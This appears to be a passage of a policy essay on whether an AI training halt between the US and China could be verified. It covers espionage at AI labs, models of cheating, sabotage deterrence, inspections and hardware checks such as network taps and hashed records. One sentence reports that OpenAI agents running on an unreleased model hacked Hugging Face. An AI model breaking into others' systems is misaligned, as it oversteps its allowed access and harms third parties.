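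The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares this to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. When a company releases nothing for six months, one possible explanation is now that it has a finished model the government won't let it sell.

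### The request to pause cryptography research

VandeHei also describes what may be the first case of an American administration asking AI companies to halt a particular kind of research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal AI center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

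These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months, although at least three companies and two agencies knew about them. China could have learned of them only through espionage. In early December, the NSA warned the public to adopt new encryption standards.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

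The statement doesn't mention a pause. The companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A complete pause would seem to rule out such tests, so the companies may have refused the request, accepted part of it, or paused and then resumed.

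They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates might help an attacker judge how difficult the weaknesses are to find, but they would also have been the best evidence available to outsiders of whether either company made a discovery after the government asked it to stop. Satellites and company accounts don't reveal this kind of research, because it needs no new building and can share chips with other work.

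### Former spies and closed offices

AI companies have also been hiring people from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation of this hiring. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, employs a former FBI official as its head of corporate security, and has a retired NSA director on its board. Anthropic has hired intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director.

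The companies have closed off parts of their offices as well. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and even senior vice-presidents at Meta need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

These precautions mean that fewer employees know what the most advanced projects are doing, so someone who resigns in protest at a false halt may have little to reveal. They don't show that a company is doing secret government work, since any company whose valuable secrets were targeted by determined thieves would take similar precautions.

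### The case for moving inside government

The best argument for putting frontier AI under government protection is that companies can't keep foreign spies out. In "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the U.S. government will have some form of project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. They would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for handling secrets, and have less freedom to leave. He thinks the government could deal with the companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without having to nationalize them.

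Aschenbrenner gives other reasons, including the danger of leaving such a powerful technology to a chief executive. But he thinks the need for security would almost be enough by itself, because a thief who copied a model's parameters would have the whole system.

Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study for the consultancy Gladstone AI. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. One researcher told them of a joke at work that theirs was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. They also argue that China may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, since American agencies don't spy on American companies.

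Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the public version of the study has redactions, so readers can't check how widespread the theft is. But the general concern is supported by former officials, who told a congressional committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The study's claim that Washington knows less than Beijing is probably out of date, now that the NSA reviews unreleased models.

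The government might not need the companies' consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets a president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. If the government took enough of the available chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Taking that many chips would also be very noticeable, because thousands of cloud customers would suddenly lose capacity.

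As of December 2026, no American government project of this kind was publicly known, but President Trump had put the director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force".

### What a rival would lose

Better security would deprive China of information it might need to trust an American halt. If Harris and Harris are right, Chinese intelligence already has sources in every leading American laboratory. The same spies who steal algorithms could report that a large training run had really ended, and Beijing would believe them more readily than it would believe Washington. A secure project would remove these sources along with the public traces.

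Preventing theft would still matter, because a stolen model could help China break a halt. No American government would knowingly let spies stay to reassure their employers. But if the government wanted a halt to influence China, it would need to replace the evidence those spies would have gathered.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is a good idea but suggests seven safety features for one. Most, including internal audits, rules for pausing in an emergency, and a board with power to block new training runs, would keep the project's leaders informed or under control. One, a team to develop ways of verifying international agreements, would directly help foreigners. Without that team, a project with the other six features could stop safely and still have no way to prove to China that it had stopped.

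### Evaluators who report to Washington

Some current proposals would make American laboratories easier to observe, at least for Americans. Amodei's legislative plan includes evaluators embedded in frontier laboratories. If the evaluators worked for the government and could attend meetings and read internal records, a company would find it very hard to deceive it about a halt.

The evaluators' findings would mostly be confidential, for the same reasons as the NSA's reviews, so China would gain only indirectly. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that a company would cheat on an American halt without Washington's knowledge, and an independent 30% chance that Washington would run a secret project itself. Their confidence in the halt is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If evaluators cut the first risk to 2%, confidence rises to 0.98 × 0.7, or about 69%. Even perfect evaluators couldn't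 raise it above 70%, because they don't reduce the risk that Washington is cheating.

If the evaluators depended on the White House, China might even see that risk as greater. If a government-led project replaced the companies, the government would be evaluating its own work.

### A real halt on a military base

A hypothetical laboratory moves its 300 researchers and 100,000 H100s onto an American military base on March 1. On April 1 its leaders decide that their newest model is too dangerous to develop further, and they stop all large training runs. They keep the chips busy running finished models for the armed forces, and the researchers switch to safety work.

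The laboratory's move to defense work in March changes nearly everything that outsiders can record. It stops publishing papers, takes down its job advertisements, ends its cloud contracts and releases no more products. Its best-known employees stop attending conferences. When the halt comes a month later, outsiders can see almost no difference, because the laboratory has already stopped publishing and its chips give off as much heat as before.

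The move to a base suggests that the laboratory is continuing frontier work, even though the signs from March might look like those of a company that had given it up. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival was 50% confident in February that the laboratory would soon halt, and thinks that 10% of laboratories about to halt would first move to a base, compared with 30% of those planning to continue. Learning of the move should lower its confidence to 25%. If outsiders have only a 30% chance of noticing continued work on the base, seeing no sign of it should raise the rival's confidence to just 32%. Had the laboratory stayed in its industrial park, the same halt would have raised it to 91%, as in the earlier example of a visible company.

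Halting training a month before the move would have helped a little. Cloud providers and departing employees could have noticed that the training runs had ended, and foreign intelligence might have learned this from them. But their evidence would cover only the old site, and from March 1 the rival would have to consider whether training had restarted on the base.

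## Whether restraint can last between a visible rival and a hidden one

The rival watching that laboratory might abandon its own restraint, even though the halt on the base was real. Pessimists make a more general argument about any two rivals, one easy to observe and the other hard:

1. The hidden side can cheat on a halt with less risk of discovery.
2. The visible side knows this.
3. The visible side therefore won't hold back.
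4. So restraint fails.

Secrecy makes cheating safer, and both sides usually know it, though how much safer depends on how long the forbidden work takes. The visible side may still have good reasons to hold back, even if it distrusts its rival.

### How much secrecy helps a cheater

Suppose outsiders have a constant chance d of discovering forbidden work each month, and the work takes T months. The probability that it stays hidden until the end is (1 − d)^T. A two-year project would have about a 29% chance of staying hidden if d is 5%, and about a 0.5% chance if d is 20%.

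Let G be what a government gains if it finishes the work undetected, and L what it loses if caught, both compared with keeping its promise. If it cares only about the average outcome, cheating pays when:

(1 − d)^T × G > [1 − (1 − d)^T] × L

Dividing both sides by L and by (1 − d)^T gives the ratio of gain to loss at which the government breaks even:

G / L = 1 / (1 − d)^T − 1

| Time the work takes | Chance of staying hidden at d = 5% | Break-even ratio | Chance of staying hidden at d = 20% | Break-even ratio |
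|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 0.17 | 51% | 0.95 |
| 12 months | 54% | 0.85 | 7% | 14 |
| 24 months | 29% | 2.4 | 0.5% | 211 |

Secrecy makes a large difference if a banned project takes two years. The hidden side would cheat if the gain were more than 2.4 times the loss, while the visible side would cheat only if it were more than 211 times the loss. But if the project takes three months, about as long as training the trillion-parameter model on 100,000 H100s, cheating can be worthwhile for either side even when the gain is slightly smaller than the loss. Visibility is therefore a weak guarantee of compliance if the agreement bans something a developer can do quickly.

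The model leaves out several things that could change these results:

- A project can stay hidden and still fail. If it had only a 50% chance of achieving its aim, both break-even ratios in the bottom row would double.
- Late discovery may cost the cheater little. A government caught in the 23rd month might already have most of what it wanted.
- Outsiders sometimes accuse the innocent. If an honest government had a 1% chance each month of suffering the same loss by mistake, keeping its promise would be worth less, and the 2.4 would fall to about 1.7.
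- The chance of discovery depends on the project. A government can finish sooner by using more chips, but a larger site is easier to find.

The calculation also requires values for the gain (G) and the loss (L), which nobody can measure. If officials estimated the gain at hundreds of times the loss, even a country whose AI work is visible would be tempted to abandon restraint.

### Whether the visible side would race

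A government whose AI efforts are visible doesn't know how likely its hidden rival is to get away with cheating, and it can easily imagine the worst, as Americans did during the missile gap. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Leaders may also get no clear evidence to correct their mistakes. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, yet some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence.

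Even if one side suspects its rival of cheating, racing is worthwhile only if the gain from keeping up exceeds the added danger, which may come from its own AI as well as the rival's.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two self-interested firms would hold back without any agreement. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's.

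If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, their formulas imply that both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing together when:

annual risk of disaster > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. α measures how much a firm benefits from its own progress and β how much its rival's progress harms it, so α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. Suppose profits would grow at 20% a year in a race, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Slowing down then reduces each firm's profit growth by ten percentage points a year, so it is worthwhile if the risk of disaster from racing is above 10% a year. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, a risk of just over 2% a year would be enough.

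This comparison shows what would be best for the two firms together, but each might still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high enough. In between, both are stable, and each firm will do what it expects its rival to do.

In this model, secrecy favors racing because a firm that can hide new capabilities before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longer it can hide them, the harder it is to sustain pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden capabilities create no risk until a firm deploys them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so a company or government racing in secret might be in danger sooner than their analysis implies. That danger gives even a well-hidden rival some reason for restraint.

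*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But the two players in its model don't respond to each other over time, so it can't show whether a moratorium would survive years of suspicion. The paper also conjectures that restraint depends on whether each country knows how dangerous the other thinks unaligned superintelligence is. Two governments could both be frightened enough to stop but still race because neither knows the other is frightened.

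Leaders' public statements give the pessimists some support. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins" and China's latest five-year plan calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Leaders who talk this way seem to be thinking more about winning than about a disaster that both countries would share. But both governments also acknowledge serious risks, especially from AI in decisions about nuclear weapons.

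A visible country could also make itself less vulnerable to a rival's cheating. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country's computer networks and armed forces could withstand a surprise, it would have less to fear from holding back while a rival secretly continued. Nobody knows whether such defenses would work against superintelligence, but they might well work against the smaller lead that a project with few chips could gain.

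### Why an honest government might refuse inspections

An honest rival might refuse inspections even though they seem like a way to end the suspicion. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors who check whether a base contains forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or how weak its other defenses are. An agreement therefore needs a level of access that lets one side be confident the other is complying without making the other unsafe, and sometimes no such level exists.

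Inspections are unnecessary if a country's own satellites and spies are good enough. Coe and Vaynman derive a condition for this. Leaving out the discount they apply to later payoffs, it is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k

Here λ is the chance that a forbidden project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for complying, W is what success is worth compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected benefit of cheating.

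Suppose success is worth 100, the reward 20 and the cost 1. If the project has a 5% chance of success in each period, the agreement holds as long as the other side has at least a 16% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 94%. The faster a forbidden AI project could succeed, the more a country needs inspections, because it can rely less on satellites and spies.

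Inspections are riskier for some countries than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical states. In one, a free press reports on public affairs, and civilian firms own the sites to be inspected. In the other, the government controls the press, and the armed forces own the sites and help keep the government in power. Inspectors would learn few new secrets in the first state and many in the second. If the United States and China agreed to equal inspections, but of commercial data centers in one country and military sites in the other, the country with military sites would reveal much more.

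Refusing inspections is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. If 90% of cheating governments and 60% of honest ones would refuse, then by Bayes' rule a refusal should lower an observer's confidence that a government has halted from 50% to 40%.

Coe and Vaynman's best example is Iraq, which had destroyed its banned weapons but still obstructed inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the organization that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

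The American search team thought instead that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure what weapons he had. Coe and Vaynman reject that view, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found ample evidence against it and none for it. If they are right, better inspections alone might not have prevented the war, because Iraq also needed some assurance that the United States wouldn't use inspections to remove Saddam.

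Open societies have also refused inspections. In the early 1930s Britain resisted them partly because they would have revealed how low its military supplies had run, and it feared France would then stop believing its promise of protection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and industrial processes. The two countries later signed a treaty with narrower inspections.

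The same theory explains why countries between the world wars limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories, however, could switch from civilian to military production. A ban on building very large data centers would resemble the limits on battleships, while a ban on training in existing data centers would be more like a limit on aircraft, because the chips used for training can also serve customers.

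Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, apply this reasoning to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely connected and hard to tell apart. Checking compliance could expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. They propose instead that leading countries and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to have recognizable features, such as distinct hardware. Such features might help countries count autonomous weapons, but they wouldn't show whether anyone had stopped training larger general-purpose models, which have no military features until someone adds them.

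China's leaders also have reason to worry about inspections because, Lonergan notes, they consider AI partly a matter of the Communist Party's own security. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the Chinese state is very good at directing companies and building infrastructure but badly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. Friedman adds that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, however well inspectors could check it. He reports that the AI Futures Project itself estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

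### Threatening sabotage instead

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that threats could restrain rivals that don't trust each other. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain total dominance through superintelligence, beginning with covert action or cyberattacks and moving on to strikes on data centers if those failed. In their account, neither country tries to build superintelligence alone because each expects the other to respond this way.

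MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival finishes a dangerous project, so it must recognize the project in time.

Jason Ross Arnold identifies four obstacles to this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

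- Chips, data centers and compute are incomplete measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a better way of using data may matter as much.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before a rival understands them.
- Development takes place in many laboratories and at many sites, which stretches intelligence agencies thin.
- Spying can itself cause conflict, partly because a spy sent to check on a project can also steal its methods.

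These obstacles could make a country miss a real project or attack an innocent one. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

The danger is much greater when the rival is hidden. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical occasions on which a country has to decide whether to attack a rival. The rival has a forbidden project on 100 of them. The country attacks whenever it receives a warning sign. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented.

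| | Visible rival | Hidden rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning sign from a forbidden project | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a warning sign from innocent work | 1% | 5% |
| Forbidden projects missed | 10 | 70 |
| Innocent projects attacked | 9 | 45 |
| Share of attacks that hit innocent work | 9% | 60% |

Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce mistaken attacks but increase misses. A country that thought a single miss would mean permanent defeat might attack on weaker evidence. Arnold worries that two countries thinking this way could each strike early because each expected the other to.

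MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that countries won't tolerate a rival's race to superintelligence, but finds several problems with the proposed threat. Hendrycks suggested using fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as a trigger, but this comes so late that the other side might have too little time to respond. A country could also approach that point in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

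The proposal is also partly circular. Its supporters hope the threat of sabotage will make countries accept inspections, but a country can't credibly threaten to sabotage AI projects that it can't see without those inspections.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. The Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them, although the author acknowledges the sample is small. The essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Those are easier to observe, but such a rule would also delay many useful applications of AI.

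In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that the dangers Arnold describes would arise in any race to superintelligence, and that countries would spy, misunderstand each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say most projections give countries months or years to respond to automated research, and that a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, the United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, but nobody has brought down its power grid. They also think countries could begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, which partly answers the charge of circularity.

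Poor visibility would be dangerous even without MAIM, but a policy of sabotage changes what happens after a mistake. In an ordinary race, a country that wrongly thinks its rival is ahead may spend more and take more risks with its own AI, while under MAIM it may attack a data center. Starting with minor sabotage would leave time to correct some mistakes if the target recognized it as a warning and did not retaliate at once.

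The argument that espionage is good enough to begin with also applies unevenly. Hendrycks and Khoja point to enormous data centers and lax security at most laboratories, but both fit American companies better than a secret military program. MAIM would therefore threaten the visible side more effectively than the hidden side. This could weaken restraint by giving a visible country a reason to hide its work.

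In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney imagines China watching the United States and gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down, so the chance of all three is about 25%. But he notes that an American government expecting to lose such a contest might decide not to race "visibly". For people who prefer an American race, he lists policies that include hardening data centers and spreading training over many sites. Both would help a country survive sabotage, and spreading out training would also make its projects harder to observe.

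### How American openness might look from Beijing

Pessimists usually assume that the United States is the visible side. Arnold agrees that US laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, because US laboratories have had poor security and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits, though he points out that Chinese companies reveal a lot by publishing their models. This seems a fair comparison of companies, but a Chinese official also has to consider what the US government might do.

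China's intelligence assessments are secret, so outsiders have to infer its view of American secrecy from what it can observe. It can read Anthropic's accounts and test OpenAI's products, but it also knows about the Pentagon's classified AI annexes, the companies' work on secret military networks and the NSA's reviews of unreleased models. None of this shows that the United States has a secret frontier project, but similar evidence in China would probably make an American analyst suspicious.

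A government planning to cheat would do so where outsiders were least likely to notice. Suppose China has a 20% chance each month of discovering forbidden work at an American company but only a 5% chance at a military laboratory. The US government would then run a secret two-year project at the laboratory, where it would have a 29% chance of staying hidden throughout. Beijing might be reassured about OpenAI and Anthropic because they are open, but it would learn little about what the government was doing.

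Because the companies are open, China might still notice if a secret project took their researchers or chips. A project that used the government's own staff and bought chips over several years would be much harder to notice.

According to Lonergan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new US–China dialogue aims to move both countries "from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan considers the dialogue a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstandings. That may be a realistic place to start, since neither country has to admit to being the harder one to observe.

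### Four combinations of visibility

Each country could be visible or hidden, so there are four possible pairings. The table uses the earlier model and assumes a two-year project and a gain ten times the loss. Under these assumptions, cheating is worthwhile at a 5% monthly chance of discovery but not at 20%.

| Pairing | Who would gain by cheating | Main threat to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both visible | Neither | Projects short enough to finish before discovery |
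| United States visible, China hidden | China | American suspicion, and Chinese fear of inspections |
| United States hidden, China visible | The United States | Chinese suspicion, and American fear of inspections |
| Both hidden | Both | Each side's worst guesses about the other |

Restraint should be easiest when both sides are visible. Coe and Vaynman expect two open societies to reach arms control agreements more easily than pairs that include a closed one, though they present this as a prediction for others to test. But visibility alone isn't enough. OpenAI and Anthropic can observe each other better than the United States and China can, since they share investors, suppliers and former employees. Leaders of both companies have called for a slower pace, but the companies have kept developing stronger models.

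If the United States is visible and China is hidden, they will probably disagree first about inspections. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. Equal access would reveal more new information about China, so it might reasonably ask for something in return, such as relief from export controls. Americans might see that as rewarding China for proving its honesty.

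The roles could reverse if American laboratories moved onto military bases while Chinese companies continued to publish their models. American officials would then have more secrets to protect from inspectors, as they did when they abandoned their "anytime, anywhere" proposal. China would be asking for access, and could point out that anyone can download its best models. But the US government would not have to believe that those were China's best, so each government might see itself as the visible side.

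When both sides are hidden, each has more reason to cheat and more reason to fear that the other is cheating. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. One advantage of mutual secrecy is that neither side gives up much more than the other by opening its sites. Some agreements are also still possible. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but reached the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. Two hidden AI rivals might similarly agree to limit the number of very large data centers and keep that promise for years, while each trained whatever it liked in the ones it already had.

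## Measures that could make a halt checkable

A government can use satellites and spies to estimate how many large data centers its rival has, but they reveal very little about what the chips inside are doing. A cooperating rival can open its buildings, list its chips and keep records of their work for others to check. A signed agreement also makes a refusal more informative, because a government that turns away inspectors after promising them access is breaking the agreement, while an honest government may have good reasons to turn away inspectors it never agreed to admit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that governments could presume that a refusal that breaks an agreement hides a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

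Inspectors would have to check that declared data centers do only what the agreement allows and search for undeclared ones, because better checks at declared sites make undeclared sites more attractive to a cheater. A company's declaration is easier to test than a state's, because the company's suppliers, lenders and government hold records that should match it.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The table summarizes the layers, and its last column shows how a state program might differ from a company.

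| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | How a state program might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips log their own work | Unsolved security problems, and older chips may need replacing | The state may control the chip's designer |
| Network taps | Record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No higher authority can order the site to admit inspectors |
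| Analog sensors | Measure power use and compare it with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers | The same |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | The state can imprison people who report |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully | The state can choose and coach the staff |
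| National intelligence | Use spies, interception and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the results | Secrets are better guarded, but a rival needs no permission to look |

Each layer can catch violations that another misses. If a company tampered with its network taps to hide a training run, its power meters might still show more electricity use than its recorded work would require, and the engineers involved might report the tampering. The paper argues that the six layers are largely independent and that any one of them, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

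That independence is less secure for a state program. Taps and sensors need inspectors inside the building, and someone also has to confirm that the chips' security features are genuine. A government that refused entry to inspectors could therefore disable all three hardware layers at once. It could also stop interviews, leaving only intelligence and whistleblowers. If a company refused entry, its own government could force it to let inspectors in.

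The hardware layers also depend on knowing where the chips are, because taps can be installed only at known sites. The search for undeclared sites therefore relies mostly on people, intelligence and chip tracking. The paper treats satellite images as a useful supplement, not a seventh layer, because they are too easy to evade.

### What could be ready, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what governments could verify now with what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

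| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

A halt in training belongs in the third row. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers and building a separate "mutually verified" data center whose equipment both governments have checked. That center would run tests on confidential records and release only the results.

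They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and secret use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies. Their "yes" is therefore stronger than if it covered only large commercial sites. But it means only that the technology could work at a military site, and an army might still refuse to let anyone install it.

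*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, seems more optimistic. It lists the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, and its rough location among the things that governments could verify "today or in the near future". But these are much easier to measure with an honest operator's help than when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors, which is the case the Oxford group had in mind.

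### Checking that a declared site runs only permitted models

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, considers two governments that agree to stop all training but keep using an approved list of existing models. It describes how each could check the other's data centers without seeing customers' data or the models.

The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can work backward from a hash to data as varied as this. The check has six steps:

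1. The inspecting government puts a tap on every cable that connects a group of servers to the outside.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The site's owner gets a copy of whatever the tap sends, to make sure that no secrets are leaking.
3. The owner stores the original traffic, or a means of reproducing it exactly, and lists what each batch contained.
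4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
5. The owner feeds the matching data into an isolated room at its own site, where each side has its own computers. They check the data against the hashes, then rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the recorded outputs.
6. If the two sides' computers agree, the result goes to both governments. Normally it only confirms which hashes passed.

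The inspectors already hold the hashes when they choose their sample, so the owner can't rewrite its records afterwards. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Trusting them would be risky, because researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which even an electron microscope can barely detect. The two governments jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy the light in a cable. The earlier *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposed the taps.

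An owner that can't produce data to match a hash has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the owner may have lied about the model, or something may have malfunctioned. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as cheating, but that cheaters could pass off violations as malfunctions if inspectors were too forgiving. The governments would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

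Inspectors need to check only a tiny share of the records. To estimate that share, suppose each record covers one second of work by an eight-H100 server, and checking any record of hidden training would show it to be false. A site with 100,000 H100s would produce about 94 billion records in the 87 days it takes to train the trillion-parameter model described earlier. If inspectors check a share s of the records and m of them are false, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − s)^m.

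| Share of the site used for hidden training | Operations in 87 days | Chance of exposure if inspectors check one record in a billion | If they check one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 × 10²⁶ | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 3 × 10²⁴ | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3 × 10²³ | 9% | 61% |

At the higher rate, the inspectors would rerun about 940 records, which would take one server 16 minutes. Real checks would probably be slower, because the inspectors' computers would differ from the owner's. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

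The taps would not record a server that trained a model without sending anything out. But the model would be of little use until its file or answers left the building, and neither would match an approved model. Someone could also carry the file out on a portable drive, so the plan includes guards and searches, as well as sensors for radio signals. Cankaya assumes the owner is a government working with all its companies, so the system should be as reliable at a state laboratory as at a company. However, the state laboratory would have to accept foreign equipment and visits from foreign inspectors.

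### Tests in 2026

The parts of this system are still experimental. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace*. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat that equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more useful than a developer's own demonstration. A site with 100,000 H100s would have thousands of racks, far more than the one in Amodo's pilot.

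Amodo has also tested a way to erase anything hidden in a server's memory, such as a partly trained model. As Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains, inspectors send enough random numbers to fill the memory, then ask for them back. A server that returns them all has no room left for anything else. Amodo wants the wipe to take minutes, but early trials on a tray of H200s ran into difficulties, partly because the devices don't give users direct control over where they store data. One outside reading of the results is that wiping a full rack would take about 24 hours and leave more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping long-term storage outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

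Of the 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs, Amodo's progress report rated only four active, according to a summary in *Fides*, a paper on an open-source network tap.

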